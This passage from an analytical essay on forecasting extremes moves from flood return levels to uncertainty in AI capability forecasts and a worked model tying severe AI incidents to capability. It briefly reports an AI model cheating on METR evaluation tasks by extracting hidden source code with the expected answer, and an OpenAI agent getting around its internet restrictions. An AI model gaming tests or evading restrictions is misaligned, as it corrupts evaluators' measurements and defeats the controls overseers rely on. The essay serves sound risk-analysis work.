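years, where $p_0$ is 0.01 and $p_1$ is 0.02. The normal approximation behind the formula is rough for such small counts, and a direct calculation gives about 850. Over 850 years, the river would exceed the flow 8 or 9 times on average if the engineer is right and 17 times if she is wrong, with the dividing line at 14. Putting the actual rainfall into the model changes the expected count but makes the observed count no less noisy.

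### Partial remedies

The reviewer can test the model at lower levels, which are exceeded more often. How much this helps depends on which parameter is wrong. In an average year, the engineer's model gives a 10-year flood of 176 and a 100-year flood of 275. Either error in the table doubles the chance of exceeding 275.

| Error in the model | True chance of exceeding 275 | True chance of exceeding 176 | Years needed if the reviewer counts floods above 176 |
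|---|---|---|---|
| True location is 132, not 100 | 2% | 23% | About 50 |
| True shape is 0.2, not 0.1 | 2% | 12% | More than 1,200 |

An error in the location parameter shows up fairly quickly. An error in the shape parameter barely changes the 10-year flood, so detecting it by counting 10-year floods takes even longer than by counting rarer ones. A model that passes a test at the 10-year level may still be badly wrong about the 100-year flood.

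Pooling sites gives more exceedances per year. If 100 gauges flooded independently and the model had the same error at each, the 850-year wait would fall to less than nine years. But one storm can flood many rivers. If the yearly exceedances at any two gauges have a correlation of 0.05, the 100 gauges are as informative as 17 independent ones, and the wait is about 50 years. At that correlation, adding more gauges cannot raise the equivalent number of independent gauges above 20. Pooling also tests the method across a region, which may hide an error at one river.

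All the gauges also share one climate, so although a hundred of them can provide a decent ex post test of the flood model, together they provide only one test of the rainfall forecast.

A forecaster can score the covariate forecast by itself, without waiting for any floods. Analysts can do the same for forecasts of AI capability, long before there are enough severe incidents to test a tail model. These tests still take time. Hausfather and colleagues left the IPCC's 2007 projection out of their main analysis because the ten years to 2017 were too short a period to conclude much.

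A rolling test is quicker, because it uses years that have already passed. The analyst fits the model to data up to 1990, for example, forecasts the next decade, then moves the cut-off forward and repeats. Tashman and colleagues used this method to estimate the forecast error variance, and the result agreed with their formulas. For the ex ante half of the test, the analyst should use covariate forecasts that were published at each date. A climate model run today over past decades has an advantage, since its builders may have tuned it knowing what happened in those decades.

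### A checklist for the reviewer

People will use most forecasts of extremes to make decisions long before they can test them. A reviewer can still check the calculation for four common faults.

1. **Is the result conditional or integrated?** The report should state either the covariate value behind the return level or the distribution over which the analyst averaged.
2. **Did the analyst simply plug in the median covariate?** The reviewer can ask for the calculation both ways, above all when frequency grows exponentially with the covariate.
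3. **Did the analyst count any spread twice?** Single-year values from a climate ensemble already contain natural variability. If she uses their whole spread as uncertainty about the average climate and then adds yearly variation, she counts that variation twice. With the engineer's five models, the standard deviation of a single year's rainfall would come out at 1.48 when it should be 1.08.
4. **Does the covariate leave its observed range?** The reviewer should ask how many past standard deviations separate the forecast from the average, and how many years on record had a value at least that high. If there were none, even an excellent ex post score on past floods says little about the link at the forecast value, because every year in the test came from inside the old range.

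## How uncertain forecasts of AI capability are

A flood engineer can at least look up this year's rainfall, but an analyst who ties severe AI incidents to capability has to estimate current capability as well as future capability. For one recent AI model, estimates of current capability differ by a factor of more than 20.

### Measuring the newest models

Many forecasts of AI capability start from the time horizons that METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each of more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then gives the tasks to an AI model and fits a curve to the results:

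$$P(\text{success on a task of length } t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

The data determine $h$ well only if the suite contains many tasks that the model fails. The best models now solve some of the hardest tasks, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its 2026 suite. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings. The long tasks are also the least well measured. In the enlarged suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, people had been timed completing only 5 of the 31 long tasks, and METR relied on estimates for the rest.

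Another difficulty is that the measured horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) evaluated in June, depends on how METR scores runs in which the model cheated. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
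|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The lowest and highest estimates are about 4.6 doublings apart. METR considers none of the three robust, and judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals. That is a reason to prefer the lowest estimate as a measure of skill at ordinary software work. The choice is less clear for forecasting incidents, because a model that breaks the rules of a test shows an ability that some incidents would require.

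METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), still describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

### Three trends from one series

METR first estimated in 2025 that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. News reports now usually quote a doubling time of four months, including Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's January fit gave 89 days for models released since 2024. The three rates give the following results after two years, starting from a horizon of 12 hours and counting 40 hours to a working week.

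| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 | 130 hours (about three weeks) |
| 4 months | 6 | 770 hours (over four months) |
| 89 days | 8.2 | 3,500 hours (nearly two years) |

The fastest and slowest trends end 4.8 doublings apart, roughly the same as the gap that the cheating rule creates in today's value. If the analyst weights the three trends equally, and does the same for the three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol, each set has a standard deviation of about 1.9 doublings. The combined standard deviation is 2.7 if the two are independent and 3.8 if they are perfectly correlated. They are probably correlated to some degree, because a high reading for the newest model also makes the recent trend look steeper.

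These figures all assume that growth stays exponential. METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves for models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted best. METR didn't fit a logistic curve, which would level off, because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. An analyst therefore can't use the time-horizon series to predict when growth will slow, although a slowdown would matter more to her forecast than any choice in the table.

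Equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equal steps in capability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the log of human time. He found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were nearly all equally hard for AI, and that difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

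This affects both the trend and the link coefficient. The time horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 40 minutes for o1, released in December 2024, and most of that rise was on the flat part of Fithian's curve. On his scale, capability therefore grew less over this period than the time horizons imply, and the later speed-up is sharper. An analyst who fitted the link coefficient to incidents from those years would divide by too large a gain in capability and so underestimate the effect of later doublings.

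### A steady index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, shows steadier progress, with the best score rising by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. Any single benchmark is uninformative once models score near 0% or 100%, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical model to combine many benchmarks into one scale.

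Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR has measured. At 14.5 points a year, the time horizon would double roughly every four months. This agrees with METR's trend, but the agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because the conversion comes from METR's own data.

Suppose the analyst knows that the index will keep rising at exactly this rate and be 29 points higher in two years. She still needs to know how much that would raise the frequency of severe incidents. The frequency would rise 56-fold if it doubled with every 5 points, but only seven- to eightfold if it doubled with every 10. A precise forecast of the index is little help when this relationship is so uncertain. The index's straight-line trend also depends partly on its scale, since another scale could rank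 all the models in the same order and still show a trend that curves upwards or flattens out.

A single index also hides differences between skills. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Epoch AI) gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. If incidents depend mainly on software skill, the overall index ranks the two models in the wrong order.

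High scores don't guarantee competence at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that now top the index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Benchmarks and work inside the laboratories

The gap is larger inside the AI companies, where researchers give the models unclear instructions and faulty tools. Naam compares the 80% horizons implied by the ECI with the success rates OpenAI and Google have published for their internal research tasks. He estimates that the real horizon is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and tool errors, and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, or about five doublings.

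A capability-indexed tail model can account for a constant gap between real and benchmark horizons. If real horizons were always a thirty-third of benchmark horizons, the difference on a log scale would be a fixed number, which the model's fitted constant would include. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would make the model less accurate because each further doubling on the benchmark would correspond to less than a doubling of real horizons.

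OpenAI's own figures support him only in part. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. METR's curve, drawn through the two success rates for each month, gives these rough horizons:

| Horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
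|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% row is only a rough guide because it extrapolates to tasks far shorter than any in those two groups. Still, the same data can show rapid or slow progress depending on the success rate chosen. On METR's own suite, the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, which suggests that the difference here comes from the messiness of real work. The agents may be improving on long tasks while still failing some short ones for reasons that more skill doesn't fix.

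The relevant success rate depends on the incident. An attacker who can run an agent a hundred times needs it to succeed only once, so even the 50% horizon may understate the threat. A company that leaves an agent to run a system unsupervised needs a much higher success rate.

Several critics go further and doubt that benchmark results are much of a guide to real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR used times from a small, unrepresentative group of people. METR concedes much of the first point. Its November update included tasks that call for judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

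### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

In November METR published evidence that the trend had changed at Anthropic. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, including unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was that progress had sped up by a factor of about 2, possibly from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Over two years, a speed-up in that range would produce 2.6 to 6 years' worth of progress at the old pace.

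METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but was very uncertain. Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The old pace may also have been unusually slow, and the index covers only tasks whose answers are easy to check.

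Epoch AI raised the second problem in its study of acceleration. The three measures that showed a speed-up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where companies can train models intensively because software can check the answers automatically. A fourth measure showed no speed-up, but it had only about a year of data from before the suspected change, too little to detect a speed-up reliably.

The cause of the speed-up affects how to extrapolate it. Faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, according to an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that Naam cites. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but companies also spend on staff and experiments. If spending is the cause, the speed-up lasts only as long as spending keeps growing at the new rate, but if AI is speeding up its own development, each improvement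 brings the next one sooner.

A hypothetical example shows how that feedback affects a forecast. If progress now runs at twice its old pace, each calendar year brings two years of progress at the old pace.

| Assumption | Progress after one year | Progress after two years |
|---|---|---|
| The pace stays at twice the old one | 2 years | 4 years |
| The pace doubles with every 4 years of progress | 2.5 years | 6.8 years |
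| The pace doubles with every 2 years of progress | 3.4 years | No finite answer |

In the last row, progress becomes infinite after about 17 months. In reality, some bottleneck would prevent this, so the row only shows that the formula fails. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about that, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. A forecast distribution for capability should therefore have a long upper tail, whose length depends on an assumption about bottlenecks that nobody outside the companies can test. If incidents rise exponentially with capability, that tail would largely determine the expected number of incidents.

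### The forecasters' record

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, predicted on 14 January 2026 that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought this forecast was much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

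She may well be right, but METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how hard it is to grade her forecast. Under METR's standard scoring, the model's result is 11.3 hours, which is below her range. If METR discards the cheating runs or counts them as successes, the result is far above it. Analysts have no way to measure AI capability as reliably as a rain gauge measures rainfall.

Forecasts of the research speed-up were also too low. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Both forecasts are below METR's confidence interval. Zvi adds that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump in the spring. The forecasters did not have the internal data that changed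 METR's estimate.

The best-known forecast is the *AI 2027* scenario, which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in 2025. Its fast-takeoff version had AI completing software tasks several months long by late 2026 and more than a year long by the end of 2027. Naam says this overstates the length of real tasks AI can complete by more than a hundredfold. Zvi reads METR's finding at Anthropic as evidence that AI research is several months ahead of the scenario. They are judging different parts of the scenario, which can be badly wrong about the length of tasks AI completes reliably and still be roughly right, or even too slow, on how much AI speeds up research.

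Other experts expect a much longer wait. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, the median expert put artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The panel used a demanding definition, AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Zvi, by contrast, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without people, less than a year away.

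The two forecasts differ partly because they are about different milestones. An AI could automate AI research years before it surpassed nearly every lawyer and teacher, so both forecasts might be right. Because the milestones differ, an analyst can't average the two dates without first converting them to a common measure, such as ECI points in a given year, and she would have to guess at the conversion. The Institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

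### What climate forecasters have in common

If one climate model projects 2 °C of warming and another projects 4 °C, the results can be compared because both models project the same quantity, under the same emissions, by the same date. AI forecasters have no shared physics or agreed experiment, and they forecast different things. Cotra forecasts a benchmark result, the Institute's panel forecasts the arrival of a loosely defined technology, and the AI Futures Project forecasts a sequence of events.

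The forecasts are also less independent than they appear. Cotra's forecast, the *AI 2027* scenario and the extrapolations that Naam criticises all depend on the METR series, which Witkin quotes the AI Futures Project calling the best benchmark available for extrapolation. An error in that series would shift all of them in the same direction, so the spread between them understates the error, as it does for climate models that share code. No one knows how to weight the AI forecasts.

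Finally, the record of AI capability measurements is short. METR re-estimated time horizons for only 14 models on its enlarged suite, and the 89-day trend uses only those from 2024 onwards. Climate scientists have measured global temperature for well over a century and can test projections from the 1970s against decades of later warming, but the oldest time-horizon forecasts are less than two years old.

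### Pauses as scenarios

An analyst can treat companies' decisions to pause work or hold a model back as scenarios, like emission paths. In August 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks, and in September it stopped more work on its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October.

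The table gives the number of doublings over the next two years if every leading developer pauses completely for the stated time.

| Doubling time | No pause | Six-month pause | One-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 4 months | 6 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 89 days | 8.2 | 6.2 | 4.1 |

A two-week pause sets capability back by about a tenth of a doubling on the middle trend, so the August pause made no visible difference to a forecast. A pause would have to last about ten months to bring the forecast on the four-month trend down to the one on the seven-month trend. If the analyst weights all nine cells equally and splits the variance as Hawkins and Sutton did for climate, the trend accounts for 57%, the pause for 39% and their interaction for the rest. These shares depend on how long a pause she considers, just as the climate shares depend on the choice of emission paths.

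The table overstates the effect of a pause by one company, because other companies would carry on. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a voluntary global slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and US President Donald Trump opposed it.

Unlike a pause in training, a delayed release holds the public frontier in place while the company's internal models improve. The models behind Anthropic's speed-up were unreleased and came from training runs that ended between July and October. OpenAI's delay to the public frontier was also brief, as Zvi's *AI #196* records the release of GPT-6.2 Astra by late November. An analyst has to choose between public and internal capability as her covariate. Internal models can cause incidents too, but outside the companies she can regularly measure only public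 capability.

### Forecasts that change the pace

Like a forecast of emissions, a forecast of AI capability can change the outcome it predicts. Investors who believe in a trend can supply the money that continues it. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes OpenAI and Anthropic competing for the longest time horizon, and companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres, partly hoping to keep METR's curve rising. It compares this to Moore's law, the prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, which held for more than 50 years.

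Measurements can also trigger precautions. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of its research progress. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor all of its internal AI development. Anthropic said in August that its models had not reached the threshold. METR's best estimate for October was a speedup of about 2 times, with a range of 1.3 to 3, and Cotra interprets the report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. When a measurement is this uncertain, its error can determine whether a company takes precautions.

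OpenAI has proposed another trigger for pacing development, based on how well models predict text after their initial training. It published this figure for its own models and invited other companies to do the same. If companies slow down when one measure passes a limit, they have a reason to improve their models in ways it doesn't capture, and its past relationship with incidents may no longer hold.

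These effects make forecasts harder to grade. If a forecast of rapid progress persuades companies to pause, actual capability will fall short of it, even if the forecaster was right about what would have happened otherwise. A reviewer would need to correct for the pause, much as Hausfather and colleagues corrected old climate projections for emissions that differed from those assumed. They had measurements of greenhouse gases, but a reviewer of AI forecasts would need to know how much each company had slowed down, and most of that information is private.

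## A worked estimate of severe AI incidents tied to capability

Turning a capability forecast into a forecast of harm requires specifying how the number of incidents depends on capability. A limited search found no published model that fits the frequency or severity of recorded AI incidents to a measure of capability. However, researchers have published several of the parts such a model would need, and the simplest version can be worked by hand.

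### The nearest published work

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a worked estimate of severe AI incidents tied to capability, with models of nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The models' input for capability is the hardest task an AI can solve on two sets of hacking tests.

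The link between test results and damage is estimated by judgement. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated it for one kind of ransomware attack, and a language model, prompted to answer as five different experts, did so for the full set of attacks. The human experts expected a much larger rise in risk than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times as large. They also disagreed more about quantities such as the number of attackers as the test tasks got harder, perhaps partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

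Another approach borrows a distribution from a similar industry. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, gives the example of a warehouse that replaces an older automated picking system with an AI-driven one. The analyst starts from the known distribution of delays under the old system, $F_0$, and adds a small probability $\varepsilon$ of an extreme failure, whose size follows a heavy-tailed distribution $F_Z$:

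$$F_{\text{AI}}(t)=(1-\varepsilon)F_0(t)+\varepsilon F_Z(t)$$

For very long delays the first term contributes almost nothing to the chance of exceedance, which is then about $\varepsilon[1-F_Z(t)]$. Raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.1% to 1% therefore makes the estimated chance of any extreme delay about ten times as high. Perrier leaves $\varepsilon$ and the shape of the tail to expert judgement until real data allow a correction. That works for a warehouse, where staff make thousands of picks and can soon see whether one in a thousand goes badly wrong, but society can't run thousands of trials of an AI catastrophe to check the expert's estimate.

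Insurance researchers have the same shortage of data. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) models a software company whose customers pay a fixed fee for capped usage. One shock, such as a fault in an AI model, could raise the cost of serving many customers at once. Gomes finds too few past losses to estimate how strongly extreme losses coincide, and sees no option but to calibrate from cloud outages and similar events. The paper is about the seller's costs, so it bears only indirectly on harm to the public.

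Some other models leave out capability. *Dark Speculation* (2025) combines imagined scenarios with a loss model in which catastrophes occur at a constant rate. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates AI companies and gives each a 20% base chance of an incident per round, a figure not fitted to data. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies extreme-value theory to a model's answers rather than to incidents. It estimates how likely each of many prompts is to draw a harmful answer, then calculates the chance that this probability exceeds a given level for the worst prompt in deployment. Researchers can test as many prompts as they like, so data are almost unlimited, but a harmful answer may not lead to actual harm.

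### The simplest model

Let $\lambda$ be the yearly number of AI incidents above some severity threshold, for example $100 million in damage. Let $x$ be the number of times the time horizon has doubled since today. The simplest capability-indexed tail model is

$$\ln\lambda=a+bx,$$

where $a$ sets today's frequency and $b$ is the link coefficient. Each doubling multiplies the frequency by $e^b$. The model assumes that severity above the threshold keeps the same distribution.

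All the inputs here are illustrative. The capability forecast for two years ahead is 6 ± 2 doublings. A four-month doubling time would give six. The ± 2 assumes more accurate forecasts than the previous section suggests, since disagreement over trends and today's measurements came to between 2.7 and 3.8 doublings there. The link coefficient is 0.262 ± 0.15, which means 30% more incidents per doubling, or 12% or 51% more if the true value is one standard error lower or higher.

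Using the best estimates alone, the frequency in two years is $e^{0.262\times6}$, or 4.8 times today's. Averaging over both errors, with the formula for a product of two uncertain numbers in an exponent, gives 10.7 times. The variance of the log of the frequency is

$$\underbrace{0.262^2\times2^2}_{\text{capability}}+\underbrace{6^2\times0.15^2}_{\text{link}}+\underbrace{0.15^2\times2^2}_{\text{both}}=0.27+0.81+0.09=1.17.$$

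The table compares this case with one in which every doubling of the time horizon doubles the frequency of incidents, so $b$ is 0.69. The errors are ± 2 doublings and ± 0.15 in both cases.

| | 30% more incidents per doubling ($b=0.262$) | Twice as many per doubling ($b=0.69$) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency in two years, best estimates | 4.8 times today's | 63 times today's |
| Frequency in two years, averaged over errors | 10.7 times | 440 times |
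| Share of variance from the link coefficient | 69% | 29% |
| Share from the capability forecast | 23% | 68% |
| Share from the two errors compounding | 8% | 3% |

The input with the larger relative error contributes more uncertainty. The relative error is 33% (2 out of 6) for the capability forecast, and 57% in the left column and 22% in the right for the link coefficient $b$. The two inputs contribute equally when $b$ is 0.45. The common claim that the spread of the covariate outweighs parameter error is therefore false in the left column and true in the right, and hardly any data exist to decide between the columns.

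Which source of uncertainty contributes most also depends on the assumed errors. If the capability forecast were uncertain by 3.8 doublings instead of 2, it would account for 47% of the variance even with $b$ at 0.262, against 38% for the link. If the larger $b$ had the same 57% relative error as the smaller one, the link would again account for 69%. The averaged frequency would then be about two billion times today's, which shows that an exponential curve can't hold that far out.

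Even the modest case is lopsided, with a median of 4.2 times today's frequency and a 5–95% range of about 1 to 34 times. The highest 5% of outcomes account for about 44% of the average of 10.7 times, so a planner who quotes that average relies heavily on the far tail of two guesses.

For the most severe incidents, the chance of at least one in a year is easier to interpret than an average frequency. Suppose such incidents now occur once in 20 years, so the chance of at least one this year is about 5%. Two years from now, the annual chance is 21% using the best estimates and 27% after averaging the chance over both errors. Treating the averaged frequency as a known rate would give 41%, which is too high because the frequency is uncertain and the same unknown value applies throughout the year.

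These multiples also need a starting rate. If four incidents above the threshold were recorded in the past year, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 9 a year, even with perfect reporting.

### What incident records can tell an analyst about the link

The main public source is the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and researchers compile largely from news reports. Its incidents include alleged harms and near misses. In March 2026 it held 1,366 incidents drawn from 5,499 reports, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies such incidents by type and severity. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) used the tracker's June 2026 export of 1,498 incidents, of which malicious actors account for 567 and failures or limitations of AI systems for 314. Each incident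 has 30 severity ratings, covering direct, indirect and inferred harm. A flood's size is a single number in cubic metres per second, but an analyst of AI incidents must decide how a privacy breach compares with an injury before setting a threshold.

In principle she wouldn't need many severe incidents to estimate $b$. The time horizon doubled seven to eight times between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. If capability rose evenly over the record and incidents occurred independently, about nine severe incidents would be enough for a standard error of 0.15. Incidents with a shared cause carry less information than independent ones, but a much larger problem is that capability has shown no variation apart from its upward trend.

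*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) reports that Stanford's annual AI Index counted 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, growth of about 56% a year. The link coefficient is the yearly growth in the natural log of the count, 0.44, divided by the number of doublings a year.

| Doubling time of the time horizon | Doublings a year | Implied $b$ | Incidents after two more years |
|---|---|---|---|
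| 7 months | 1.7 | 0.26 | 2.4 times as many |
| 4 months | 3 | 0.15 | 2.4 times as many |
| 89 days | 4.1 | 0.11 | 2.4 times as many |

The last column is the same in every row because the analyst divides by the doublings to get $b$ and then multiplies by the same doublings to make the forecast, which only extends the calendar trend. An analyst who takes $b$ from the top row and six doublings from the middle row gets 4.8, as in the worked example, but those two inputs are inconsistent. In practice the errors in $b$ and $x$ are linked, and treating them as independent, as the example does, can exaggerate both the forecast and its spread.

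Flood engineers avoid this problem because rainfall goes up and down. Faulkner and colleagues could remove the trend from their covariates and still estimate the link between rainfall and floods from the differences between wet and dry years. Frontier capability only goes up, and nearly everything else about AI goes up with it. A better estimate of $b$ would have to come from comparisons within a single year, for instance between more and less capable systems doing the same job.

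### Wider use

More people use AI every year, so incidents would increase even if the risk per use stayed the same. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to separate growth in usage from changes in risk per use. They built an index of incidents from the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, and an index of usage from user numbers, message and token counts, and business spending. From 2023 to 2025 the incident index rose 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80%.

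On a four-month doubling time those two years contain six doublings. The link coefficient is then 0.22 for the total number of incidents and −0.27 for incidents per unit of usage. The sign depends on whether the analyst divides by usage. She could include usage, $u$, as a second covariate:

$$\ln\lambda=a+bx+c\ln u$$

If incidents are proportional to usage, $c$ is 1 and $b$ is −0.27. If usage has no effect of its own, $c$ is 0 and $b$ is 0.22. Both versions reproduce the 2023–2025 growth exactly. If usage grows only fourfold over the next six doublings, the first version forecasts about a fifth fewer incidents than today, and the second forecasts nearly four times as many as today.

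Trout and colleagues acknowledge that their indices are weak. They have three yearly data points, some series have no 2023 figures, and the incident index mixes actual harms with harms that companies prevented. Depending on which series is dropped, the estimated growth in incidents ranges from 2.5-fold to 5.9-fold. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI and did the analysis. The fall in incidents per use is believable, but the 80% estimate is too unreliable to use in a forecast.

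In theory, some accidents may become less frequent as capability rises. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a simple model in which a long task consists of many independent steps and fails if any step fails. The time horizon is then inversely proportional to the error rate per step, so doubling the horizon halves that rate. On a short task of fixed length, failures would roughly halve with each doubling, which makes $b$ about −0.69. The gain disappears if users respond by delegating tasks twice as long.

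Greater skill has the opposite effect on attacks, because it helps the attacker succeed. A single link coefficient for all AI incidents averages these opposite effects, so its value will drift as the mix of accidents and attacks changes. The analyst should fit accidents and attacks separately, even though this leaves less data for each.

### Safeguards and reporting

Companies add safeguards as their models become more capable, so a fitted $b$ measures the effect of capability after safeguards have offset part of it. For example, Anthropic at first restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws, to give defenders time to fix them. This kept the number of people able to misuse the model from jumping along with its capability.

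Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, separates the steps at which a safeguard can act. For harm that starts with a technical failure, the expected loss from one use of a system is

$$P(\text{failure})\times P(\text{harm}\mid\text{failure})\times\operatorname{E}[\text{severity}\mid\text{harm}].$$

Srivastava stresses that this is an identity, not a validated forecasting model. It is still useful here because each factor can respond differently to capability, and the factors' logs add. Suppose that incidents would grow by 0.5 per doubling on the log scale without safeguards, and that improving controls reduce this by 0.24, so that recorded growth is 0.26. If the controls then stopped improving, six more doublings would multiply incidents by 20 instead of 4.8, and the earlier record would have contained no sign of this.

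Reporting distorts the count itself. A constant rate of under-reporting does no harm to $b$, because it lowers every year's count by the same proportion and changes only $a$. A changing rate does. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters that an event must pass before it enters a public database:

1. Someone can detect the harm.
2. Someone recognises that AI caused it.
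3. A record of it survives.
4. The record reaches a person who reports it.
5. The database picks up the report.
6. The event fits the database's definition.

If each filter passes 70% of events, the database captures 12% of them, and if each passes 80%, it captures 26%. Improving the filters from 70% to 80% would therefore more than double recorded incidents without any change in actual harm. Spread over six doublings, that improvement would add 0.13 to $b$, half the value in the worked example.

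The direction of the bias is uncertain. Press attention to AI raises the count, but journalists may stop covering failures that have become routine. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing under-reporting outweighs the extra attention, which would make the true $b$ higher than the estimate from recorded incidents. Mandatory reporting would suddenly raise the count for reasons unrelated to capability. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) uses whether a country has any recorded incidents to measure how visible AI failures are there.

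*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Chen, Chhun and colleagues, 2026) concludes that incident databases cannot measure risk unless analysts also know how many systems are in use and what fraction of incidents people report. This information is available for self-driving cars, because their operators must report crashes and the distance driven is known. An analyst could fit a credible model of their incident rates today, but would need to replace the time horizon with a measure of driving skill.

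### Levels of capability that nobody has seen

The next frontier model is by definition more capable than any in the record, so a forecast must assume that the linear relation $\ln\lambda=a+bx$ still holds beyond the observed range of capability.

There are reasons to doubt that it will. Nguyen and Fithian found that equal multiples of the time horizon are not equal steps in difficulty, so there is no strong reason to expect each doubling to have the same effect on incidents. Capability may also matter little until it passes a threshold. The simulated experts in the cyberattack study often described narrow bottlenecks, such as writing a sophisticated exploit, beyond which an AI would become much more dangerous. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a theoretical paper, finds that random movements of an AI system near such a threshold can produce a heavy-tailed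 distribution of damage. An analyst who fitted her line to data from below the threshold would get a $b$ near zero and underestimate the incidents above it.

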